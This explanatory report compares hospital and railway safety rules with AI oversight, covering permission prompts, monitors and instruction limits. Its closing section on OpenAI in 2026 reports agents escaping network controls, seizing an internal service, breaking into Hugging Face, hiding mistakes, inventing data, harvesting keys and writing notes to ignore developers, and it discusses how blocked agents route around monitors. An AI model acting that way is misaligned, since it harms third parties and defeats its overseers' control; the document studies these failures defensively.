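Carthey, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Breaking the rules*, counted the policies and guidelines on the intranets of three central London NHS trusts, which run hospitals. Each trust had between 192 and 457, and staff also had to follow rules from government and professional bodies. An estimated 75 guidelines and policies covered the care of one elderly patient who needed emergency surgery for a broken hip.

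The doctor in charge of an anaesthetics department had to keep up with 21 organisations that published relevant guidelines. The Department of Health's website had more than 3,000 guidelines, and the website of NICE, which issues national clinical guidance, had more than 1,000. Neither site had a section on anaesthesia. Carthey and colleagues concluded that full compliance was impossible in practice.

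Some staff broke rules because they couldn't find them. One set of operating theatres kept its policies on a "J drive" that very few staff knew about. Other theatre staff said they could never find the section on controlled drugs in a 122-page medicines policy. Organisations wrote such long policies partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Duplicates and old versions caused a different problem, because staff could faithfully follow the wrong rule. An inquiry into a patient's death from a spinal injection of vincristine, a cancer drug, found two versions of the ward's guidelines. The protocol also mentioned a more detailed one for giving such drugs, but not its name or where to find it.

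Hospitals also wrote trivial policies in response to single incidents, including some on wearing Crocs in operating theatres, answering the telephone and greeting visitors. Carthey and colleagues thought such policies could lower morale and make staff less willing to follow important ones. If so, adding a rule after an incident could make a hospital less safe even when the rule itself is sensible and easy to follow.

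An AI company could easily avoid some of these problems, because an agent can search 457 policies in seconds and software can replace an old version of a policy everywhere at once. Contradictory rules would be harder to deal with, because the agent would still have to choose between them.

The London study counted rules and explained how they might confuse people, but it didn't measure harm, so the trust with 457 policies may have been safer than the one with 192. The vincristine case comes closest to showing harm, but one death can't show how often duplicate guidelines injure patients.

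### Detailed procedures and treatment errors

*Safety climate in health care organizations* (Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern, 2005) surveyed 632 people in 46 hospital units about safety in their units, including how detailed the procedures were, and compared their answers with the number of treatment errors. The relationship was curved.

*Complex Procedures Can Increase Accidents* (2021), a short summary from the chemical engineers' association AIChE for its members, reports a U-shaped relationship between written procedures and errors across 47 units. Having some written procedures went with fewer errors than having none, but errors rose again as procedures became longer and more detailed. A new rule could therefore help a hospital that has few rules and harm one that has many, although the summary's title mentions only the harm.

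Errors might also cause detailed procedures. According to AIChE, hospitals typically responded to a serious error by adding steps to the procedure. A unit that made many errors would then end up with long procedures even if their length did no harm. The correlation doesn't show whether the detail led to the errors or resulted from them. The study measured how detailed the procedures seemed to staff, and an overworked team might find the same document more burdensome than a team with time to read it.

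How well rules fit the work may matter as much as how detailed they are. In *Treatment Errors in Healthcare*, the same researchers studied 21 units in one hospital and checked their results in 15 units of another. Units had fewer errors when staff considered procedures suitable for their daily work, but only where managers took safety seriously in practice. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* (Teuma Custo, Teuma Custo and Buttigieg, 2019) surveyed 215 staff in Malta and also found fewer incidents where procedures seemed suitable. The correlation was −0.27, so suitability accounted for only about 7% of the variation in incidents.

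*Patient safety subcultures among registered nurses and nurse assistants*, an interview study in Swedish hospitals, includes two nurses whose accounts could fit opposite ends of the U. One said the ward had hardly any written routines, so people worked as they always had. The other said there were a lot of routines, and perhaps 80% of error reports were about departures from them. The second complaint also shows a problem with using incident counts to measure safety. Each new rule is one more that can be broken, so reports can increase even if patients are no worse off.

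### Warnings that doctors override

Researchers can study computer warnings more precisely than written policies, because the software records every response. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the system may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug interactions. Prescribers overrode 80% of the warnings on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

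Many of these overrides were good decisions, but the proportion varies too widely across studies for a single figure to mean much. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies covering several kinds of medication alert. Pharmacists and other experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy warnings and 0% to 95% for drug interactions.

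Data from individual hospitals show why doctors override warnings so often. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 warnings at a large teaching hospital, all for interactions the software classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood-thinning drugs caused half of the warnings.

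Other overrides put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction warnings most often. Reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Only five of the 23 studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues looked at whether inappropriate overrides increased harmful drug effects, and all five found that they did.

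Even so, the warnings seem worth having. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that these systems reduce medication errors overall. A warning system can help patients even if doctors override four warnings in five. It is harder to determine whether adding another warning would improve the system.

### When another reminder makes things worse

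In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about a fifth of them. For each additional reminder per visit, the chance that a clinician accepted any given one was 30% lower.

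That figure makes it possible to estimate when a new reminder does more harm than good. If a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when there is only one per visit (an invented starting point), the results are:

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each one | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |
| 10 | 2% | 16 |

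The number of reminders a clinician acts on is highest when they receive three, whatever the starting percentage, and falls with each one after that. With six, the clinician accepts no more than with one. Because the 30% figure is statistically uncertain, the peak could be anywhere from two to five reminders. The clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2.

In the earlier model of reviewers' workload, an overloaded team still reads 100 alerts a day and misses only the excess. If reviewers behave like these clinicians, that assumption is optimistic, because extra alerts would also make them read the first 100 less carefully.

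The estimate comes from comparing clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, so trials that switch alerts off are a better test of cause and effect. Contrary to the usual idea of fatigue, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, and that responses to six new reminders didn't decline over time. Acceptance varied with how many reminders arrived at once and how many were repeats. Each five-point rise in the percentage of repeats went with a 10% lower chance of acceptance.

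Other research conflicts with parts of this. An earlier study cited by Ancker and colleagues found that the response rate to an alert prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A review they cite found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

Researchers rarely say what they mean by alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a definition usable for deciding whether fatigue was present. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, since doctors may be correctly ignoring bad warnings. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a large, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. To use this test, an AI company has to measure how well its reviewers respond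 before it adds more alerts.

### People who approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate on its own is weak evidence of carelessness.

Anthropic also ran an experiment to test attention. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the ordinary one in a permission request. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

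An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. A human approval step may therefore add very little to a good automated one.

Anthropic published these results while making the automated check its default, so it had a reason to want the human reviewers to do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer might be more careful with a company's customer database, though perhaps less so when rushing to meet a deadline.

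Developers don't appear to be very careful in practice. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed actions without being asked each time, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a person might approve an installation command that looks routine without knowing that the script it runs will delete files. These reports can't show how often approval prevents damage, because they only cover cases where agents mishandled files.

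Repeated approval can also mislead a company that wants to reduce the number of approval requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry and may not trust the agent at all. Software that treated those clicks as lasting permission could create a rule from approvals the person gave without paying attention.

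But people who stop approving every step may still be supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking each command.

People also seem to pay more attention when a request gives them something to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the difference must come from plans being easier to disagree with, since a user may reject one over taste. Still, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a single-line raw command, which gives users little information to base a decision on.

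A company could use its reviewers' attention better by asking them to review a few plans instead of hundreds of commands. This wouldn't catch every incident. The charting agent, for instance, would probably have proposed a harmless plan and departed from it only when the local program failed.

### Models with long lists of instructions

An AI model may also miss some of the rules on a long list. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 simple instructions, each of which was to include a particular keyword. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of instructions, then declined more sharply.

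*Instruction Capacity* (2026) proposes a way to measure that limit. A model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. Because the rules are independent and every replacement is either right or wrong, the researchers can calculate how many rules the model can follow at a given accuracy. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19.

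An agent that follows each safety rule 95% of the time can still break at least one on most jobs. In the workload model, the company that retired 2% of its rules each week ended up with 42. If all 42 were instructions that applied to every job, and the agent followed each one 95% of the time independently of the others, it would follow the whole list on only 12% of jobs. With 99% accuracy on each rule, it would follow the whole list on 66% of jobs and break at least one rule on the other third. With 99.9% accuracy, it would follow the whole list on 96% of jobs.

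Some rules are also much harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on single instructions before combining them. The model always included a licence notice in its code when asked, but it followed a rule about the length of variable names only 79% of the time and wrote the required number of sentences 73% of the time. Adding one difficult rule could therefore cause more violations than adding ten easy ones.

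GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are far behind the models that companies now use as agents, so 38 rules is not a reliable estimate of the current limit. The testing method will probably stay useful for longer than that number. A company could run a similar test whenever it changes its model or lengthens its instructions, to check whether accuracy on the old rules has dropped.

Such tests leave out much of what makes safety rules difficult to follow. Replacing a word doesn't conflict with anything else the model is trying to do, whereas the charting agent broke its only rule to finish its job. The tests also don't show whether a model will lose track of its instructions during a long job, as OpenAI's models did. Keeping the list of rules short is sensible, but it won't solve either problem.

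### Monitors that don't get tired

Anthropic's automated check performs steadily, which is the clearest difference between an AI monitor and a hospital doctor. A company can run it on every action without its performance declining. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt, which was almost exactly what the charting agent did.

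But the check is also a language model with a list of instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version with more than twenty rules for blocking actions, along with exceptions for harmless ones. If Anthropic added a rule after every incident, the check could eventually have the same trouble with a long list as any other model.

The earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. This is a small example of a fault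 that another written rule couldn't easily fix.

A monitor that blocks harmless actions also creates work for the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. A short task is unlikely to involve that many, but an agent that works for days might reach that number. The user would then have to judge commands from work they hadn't been watching.

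When a doctor accepts a drug warning and changes the prescription, the danger is usually over, but a blocked agent looks for another way to finish the task, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out. Each new dangerous attempt is another one the monitor may miss. If the monitor had a 17% chance of missing each attempt and the misses were independent, at least one of three dangerous attempts would get through 43% of the time. The limit of three blocks in a row reduces this risk by bringing in a person, but that person sees only the cases where the monitor has not already let something through.

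## Can accumulated rules be removed? Railway rulebooks and hospital alerts

If extra rules and warnings make people less attentive, an organisation should gain from removing some of them. Few organisations try this, because adding a rule is much easier than removing one. But in the 1990s and early 2000s, several American freight railways rewrote their whole safety rulebooks, and researchers compared the rules and the injuries before and after the change.

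### How railway rulebooks grew

Early railway companies sometimes relaxed their rules. Horne (2008), in *British Railway Rule Books*, describes a wagon weight limit on the Monmouthshire Canal Company's lines. The limit was 70 hundredweight (about 3.6 tonnes) in 1795. After a number of rails broke, the company cut it to 30 hundredweight by 1799, then raised it in stages back to 70 by 1830. Stronger rails may explain the increases. The company could also see quickly whether each new limit was safe, because a broken rail stopped the traffic.

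Most later rules were harder to test, and they piled up. According to Heimplaetzer (2007), railway managers came to treat the railway as "clockwork" and relied on strict rules that left staff little room for judgement. By the end of the twentieth century, an American railroad could easily have more than 500 safety rules. *The Impact of Participatory Safety Rules Revision on Incident Rates, Liability Claims* (2007), a study for the Federal Railroad Administration, traces this growth to injuries, mergers and liability law.

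One worker told the researchers about a rule that employees must open cans with a can opener, made after someone cut himself using a pocketknife instead. Supervisors who had seen an employee killed or hurt often said they never wanted to live through it again, and writing a rule was something they could do about it.

American railroads went through at least 170 mergers and acquisitions between 1865 and 1995. These added many rules at once, because most companies did little to remove duplicates or resolve contradictions when they combined two rulebooks.

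Liability law then gave railroads a reason to keep every rule. Most American employers pay injured workers fixed benefits regardless of who was at fault, but a railroad's payment depends on fault. If the railroad can show that the worker broke a rule, it may pay less, so a rule can save it money even if nobody reads it. BNSF alone estimated its personal injury costs at $207 million in 2000. An AI company that expects lawsuits has a similar reason to keep a control even if it catches nothing.

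In a 1991 survey of railway workers that the researchers cite, 80% thought the rules were mainly about pinning blame, and 95% thought they couldn't finish their work on time if they followed every rule. None could remember consulting the rules during a job in the previous six months.

### A stricter test for a rule

The study covers three railroads (CSX, Kansas City Southern and Canadian National/Illinois Central) and one barge line, American Commercial Barge Lines. All four hired the same consultants and had their workers do most of the rewriting. A core team wrote the rules that applied to everyone, and smaller teams wrote rules for each craft, such as track engineers or clerks.

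The teams kept a rule only if people could obey it 100% of the time and it described the only proper way to do the task. Any rule that failed either condition became a recommended practice, which workers could follow or not as the situation required. The can-opener rule would fail, since some cans have a ring pull.

Workers also knew of hazards that the rule-writers had missed. One old rule required leggings from knee to shoe in certain areas where people worked with hot metal. Welders and fitters pointed out that anything hot that fell into the top of a legging would burn them worse than if they wore none, so the company changed the rule.

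The new rules were shorter but not always looser. An old rule at Illinois Central listed several acceptable ways to light a welding torch, while the new one allowed only approved flint strikers. The researchers wondered whether the teams would have to go through the process again if the railroad switched to electric lighters.

The work took each carrier at least six months. Some managers feared they were "giving the keys to the inmates", and some workers feared that fewer rules would mean more injuries. At one company's meetings, someone threw a book through a wall and others threw chairs. At least one company's lawyers also resisted because they saw the rulebook as protection against claims. An executive at another carrier, which had put lawyers on its teams, argued that a short rulebook was easier to defend in court because the company could train people properly in a few rules, and workers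 and managers agreed on which ones to enforce.

The same test would sort some of the rules for the agent that uploaded customer records to a public site. "Never upload files to public sites" would fail if the company's agents also publish open-source software. A ban on uploading customer records would probably pass. An instruction to use the local charting program would become advice, because other programs can draw charts safely. But advice leaves room for discretion, and giving discretion to an agent is riskier than giving it to a welder.

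### How many rules were left

The consultants counted the rules in the old and new books by hand:

| Carrier | Items in the old book | New core rules | New craft rules | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSX | 900 | 17 | 107 in two crafts; no count for two others | At least 124 |
| Kansas City Southern | 742 | 17 | 660 | 677 |
| Canadian National/Illinois Central | 1,360 | 18 | 670 | 688 |
| American Commercial Barge Lines | 400 | 24 | 101, including recommended practices | 125 |

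The total at Kansas City Southern fell by only 9%, despite the drop from 742 items to 17 core rules. Even that comparison is rough, because the old books mixed safety rules with operating rules, training material and job aids, and some of those items may have moved to other documents.

Individual workers may have gained more than the totals suggest. At Kansas City Southern, someone who worked on the trains now had 110 rules to follow (17 core and 93 craft), a clerk had 115, a track engineer 244 and a mechanic 259. Probably few of the 742 old items applied to everyone, but the old book didn't make clear which ones did. AI companies could give each agent only the rules that apply to its job, which would bring a similar gain without removing any rules.

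### What happened to injuries

The researchers had injury data for the three carriers that had finished their revisions. They measured reportable injuries, illnesses and deaths per 100 full-time workers a year, and asked whether each carrier's trend changed more than the rest of its industry's.

Kansas City Southern had the best result. Before 1999 its rate was rising by about 0.15 a year while the rest of the industry's was falling by about 0.21. From 1999 its rate fell by about 0.36 a year while the rest of the industry's levelled off. If the programme had done nothing, a difference this large would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), just above the usual 5% threshold. The p < 0.01 in the study's summary is for the change at Kansas City Southern alone, without comparing it to the rest of the industry.

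The data cover only four years before and four years after the programme began, and the rate rose again in 2002. Kansas City Southern had also been getting worse before the programme. The researchers think this strengthens the case that the programme worked, but a company that starts a safety programme after a bad run will often improve anyway.

After the programme began, injuries at CSX declined at almost the same rate as in the industry (p = 0.60). The main text describes an immediate drop at CSX as statistically significant, but the appendix gives it a p-value of 0.79, so it could easily be chance. Injuries did fall earlier at CSX than elsewhere, but the industry soon caught up.

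The barge line showed no benefit. If anything, its improvement slowed slightly relative to its industry, though the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 in the text, 0.13 in the appendix). The company also went through four mergers and acquisitions between 1996 and 2000, so its later figures include workers from other firms.

All these results depend on which start date is used for the programme. The researchers first used the date when each carrier began rewriting its rules, and found no effect at any of the three. Safety executives then told them that the programme had really started about a year earlier, when managers began involving workers in safety and, at Kansas City Southern, punishing rule violations less. The improvement at Kansas City Southern appears only with the earlier date. Even if it was real, it may have come mostly from better relations between managers and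 workers rather than from the shorter rulebook.

The interviews were more positive. Most interviewees said that compliance had improved, and executives at two carriers said that injury claims had fallen. But there were only 11 interviewees, all closely involved in the revisions, and the companies didn't supply records to back up either statement.

No carrier had an obvious surge in injuries after cutting its rulebook, which may be the most useful finding for someone who wants to do the same. Workers feared that removing rules would lead to many more injuries, and that doesn't seem to have happened, though the data are too limited to rule out a modest increase.

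### How CSX got its rules back

CSX finished its revision in 1993. The senior manager who sponsored it left in 1995, and the new leader said the rulebook looked like a cartoon. One respondent said, "We didn't have time to develop deep roots." By the interviews in 2001 and 2002, CSX had added 300 to 400 rules, roughly one a week.

CSX had also taken over part of the railroad Conrail in 1999, and the Federal Railroad Administration study suggests that Conrail's rules made CSX's rulebook less clear. Injury rates at CSX had started to rise again by the late 1990s. The extra rules, new technology and an influx of inexperienced staff may all have contributed.

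Workers at CSX kept their strong role on the committee that maintained the core rules, yet the rulebook still grew. Involving workers may produce better rules, but it doesn't guarantee a short rulebook.

### Europe's attempts to manage railway rules

*Management of Safety Rules* (Hale, Heijer and Koornneef, 2003) draws on a study of European railways to describe good and bad practice in managing rules. Hale and colleagues observed that investigators usually check whether someone broke a rule after an accident, but that researchers had written surprisingly little about how to decide which rules an organisation needs or how to keep them appropriate.

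*Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, describes a fuller framework for managing rules as a loop of nine steps. Managers watch how people use the existing rules, find out why people break them, enforce the good rules and deal with exceptions. They redesign or scrap bad or superfluous ones. Then they work out which risks still need a rule, write it, test it, and train people to use it. Many organisations respond to an incident by going straight to writing a rule, which leads to rules like the one about can openers.

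The loop breaks when the rules come from outside the company. A company can't scrap a regulator's rule that doesn't fit its work, so it has less reason to check whether the rule is any good. It can only lobby for a change, which may take years. Hale, Borys and Adams base this argument on the literature and did not measure the effect. They wrote their paper for the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours lighter regulation. Their argument is still relevant to OpenAI's proposal that governments turn the lessons of AI incidents into regulation. A developer can switch off its own monitor when a better one comes along, but if the law requires the old one, the developer may have to run both.

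One remedy is for regulators to set goals, such as a limit on emissions, and let companies work out the details. Small companies often dislike this because they don't have the experts to turn a goal into instructions. The Dutch government has asked industry groups to write the detailed rules and promised to repeal most of its own. That should give companies more sense of ownership, but it doesn't reduce the total number of rules.

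Norway's railways tried to rebuild their rules from first principles. Project teams were supposed to analyse the risks, set goals from that analysis, and derive detailed instructions from the goals. *Revising rules and reviving knowledge* (2006), a doctoral thesis based on documents and interviews with participants, followed four of these projects. All four abandoned the plan and started from the existing rules and the teams' own knowledge of railways, using the risk analyses as a supplement. The thesis calls this "reverse invention".

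According to the thesis, this happened because the old rules contained knowledge that had been important for running trains safely, and the new method didn't take enough account of it. Discussing the rules brought that knowledge back to mind, but the teams then wrote it down in a more abstract form, without much of the context that would help later staff judge when it applied. In *Does safety science contribute to marginalization of practical knowledge?*, Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen use Norwegian railways and shipping to explore a similar concern, that safety experts' general methods may push aside what experienced staff know.

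An old rule that looks pointless may therefore be the only record of something that went wrong decades ago. AI companies' rules are much newer, and the people who wrote them are often still around to explain them, so now is a good time to write the reasons down.

The European Union has taken a more forceful approach to duplicate rules. A railway safety directive called for common rules to gradually replace national ones. Progress was slow at first, and Mitra (2004) reported in *Synthesis of SAMRAIL findings* that countries had yet to start notifying the EU of their national safety rules. The EU's railway agency has since listed the requirements that European rules already cover, according to ERA (2022). National governments may not add rules on those subjects. Local instructions can't contain extra requirements either, so a deleted rule can't return in that form. This approach deals with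 duplication but doesn't remove common rules that are useless.

### Switching off a hospital alert

A hospital can delete a computer warning much faster than a railroad can rewrite a rulebook, and its software records how doctors responded to that warning. Half of the large teaching hospital's 38,409 warnings were about one combination of blood-thinning drugs, so that warning is the obvious candidate for deletion.

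Deleting that warning would halve the number of alerts doctors see, but it could also prevent some good decisions. If doctors heeded 12% of the warnings about that combination, the same as the overall rate, the hospital would lose about 2,300 useful responses. Doctors would have to heed 24% of the remaining warnings, instead of 12%, to make up for that loss.

That is conceivable. If these doctors responded like the New York clinicians, removing two warnings per visit would roughly double the chance that a doctor heeded each remaining one. But a vaccination reminder is quite different from a warning about bleeding, so the comparison may not hold.

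The hospital also couldn't judge the change by its override rate. Suppose doctors heed 4% of one group of 500 warnings and 20% of another group of 500, which comes to 120 of the 1,000, or 12%. If the hospital deletes the first group and nobody's behaviour changes, the share heeded rises to 20%, which looks like a big improvement, but the number heeded falls from 120 to 100.

The override studies can't show whether removing a warning harms patients, because they examined warnings that were still switched on. A proper trial would switch the warning off for a random half of doctors and compare how many patients in each group had a serious bleed. If 1% of patients normally have one, the trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2%. A small trial that finds no increase in harm is therefore only weak evidence that removing a warning, or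 any other safety practice, is safe.

AI companies can run such trials more easily because they can stage incidents without causing a real leak. A company could plant 1,000 dangerous actions among ordinary ones, switch a monitor off for half of them, and count how many of that half get past the remaining controls. If those controls stop nearly all of them, the monitor is probably redundant. The result applies only to the kinds of danger the company thought to plant.

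### One clear-out or regular removal

The earlier model of reviewers' workload shows why a single clear-out does little in the long run. In that model, the company that never retired a rule had 130 after three years. If it cut them to 17, the number of core rules at CSX, then went back to adding 0.83 a week and retiring none, its reviewers would fall behind again after about 20 weeks, and it would be back to 130 rules in a little over two and a half years. If it kept adding rules at that rate but retired 2% of its rules each week after the cut, it would never have more than 42.

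So the scrapping step in Hale's loop has to be a routine part of someone's job. CSX relied on a sponsor who left. The European list of forbidden national rules should last longer, because it doesn't depend on one manager's enthusiasm. An AI company could get some of the same protection by giving every new rule an owner and an expiry date. Someone would then have to justify keeping the rule, whereas people usually have to justify removing one.

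Expiry dates suit some controls better than others. A company can probably remove a written rule or a narrow monitor that has changed nothing in a year, if planted tests show that other controls cover the same danger. But a network boundary that has stopped nothing in a year may still be the only thing keeping an agent off the internet, so the company should remove it only if the hazard has gone.

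## OpenAI in 2026, where fixes were followed by further incidents

Hospitals and railways have had decades to find out whether their fixes work. OpenAI added about a dozen controls between July and November 2026, while also developing more capable models. Most of what outsiders know about these controls comes from OpenAI, either directly or through news reports on its documents.

### July: a fix that lasted two days

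Agents in OpenAI's research environment got their software from an internal service, partly so that they wouldn't need a direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents began using this service in May to leave one another messages asking for files they needed. By 26 May, some had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around that time.

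Another warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents taking a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it.

OpenAI made its first fixes on 5 and 6 July, blocking the weak points that the agents had exploited, limiting what they could ask the service to do, and no longer giving new jobs a shared login. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and they later used a second, previously unknown weakness in the same service to get past OpenAI's network controls. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test.

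The first fixes closed particular routes, but the hazard remained because agents skilled at hacking could still use a service connected to the outside world. Engineers couldn't have patched a weakness they didn't know about, but they could have asked whether the tests needed the service at all. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, although other employees had seen it in May and June. This resembles the hospital drug error Leveson describes, in which each person had only part of the necessary information.

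Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible. Its second round of fixes was much broader. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, blocked the hacking test from running, and initially denied research jobs any outside network access. They then removed the software service from the environment. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage.

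### August: a pause and wider monitoring

OpenAI's next slowdown began when a test result left it unable to rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. The company announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

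On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made them more urgent. Astra had played no part in the breach. Some of the August controls were therefore a response to what a model might do, so OpenAI was not only fixing problems after finding them.

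The main change was to monitoring. OpenAI had mostly monitored its internal coding agents and most advanced training runs, and had not covered every job in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach. If a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

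OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the breach and getting better at recognising the behaviour involved. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test in response to the alert on 27 June.

OpenAI already offered customers some of this protection through a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In early experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July sessions that OpenAI tested. The hacking tests ran without the customer safeguards, so they needed stronger containment, which OpenAI didn't have.

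### September: six disclosures and another escape

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The six incidents OpenAI disclosed on 16 September were varied. Fried and Sabin describe models that hid mistakes, invented missing data, and searched public code for other people's access keys. One model's notes to itself included instructions to ignore messages from its developers. Another incident involved using the software service as a message board, so at least one of the "new" incidents overlaps with the events before the July breach.

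OpenAI set its reporting targets of six and twelve business days at the same time. The company was criticised for its handling of an earlier episode in which its models edited a wiki. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI then explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, "largely as a research question" to be covered in research publications.

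OpenAI had accepted reporting deadlines before it set these targets. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed a European Union code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for other serious harm. Those reports go to the authorities, whereas OpenAI's new ones go to the public. The EU deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI's six-day target applies to cases it has already judged ready for disclosure, and complex cases involving other organisations take longer.

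On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment and reached an outside chatbot. This was the case in which the job ran for hours after a person began checking it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the network filtering while trying to answer a research question, and that someone had to stop the job by hand because the automatic shutdown failed. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the job after 30 minutes unless they had shown that the alarm was false, so either the rule didn't cover this alert or nobody carried it out in time.

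OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocking at two independent layers. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run. In August it had said it was designing its network so that no single compromised job or service could open a way to the internet. The September gap suggests that this work was incomplete.

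Under the new reporting process, OpenAI published its account of the escape within a week. On 25 September it released other cases, including one in which a model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Older cases had taken far longer to come out. An agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September.

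On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. It said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on an advanced model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. They are early steps towards the full safety cases that OpenAI eventually wants.

### October and November: training offline

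In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The same month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment for training and testing. The company had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Agents had done all three in July. OpenAI was still finding the same kinds of weaknesses, but now through deliberate tests instead of a breach at another company.

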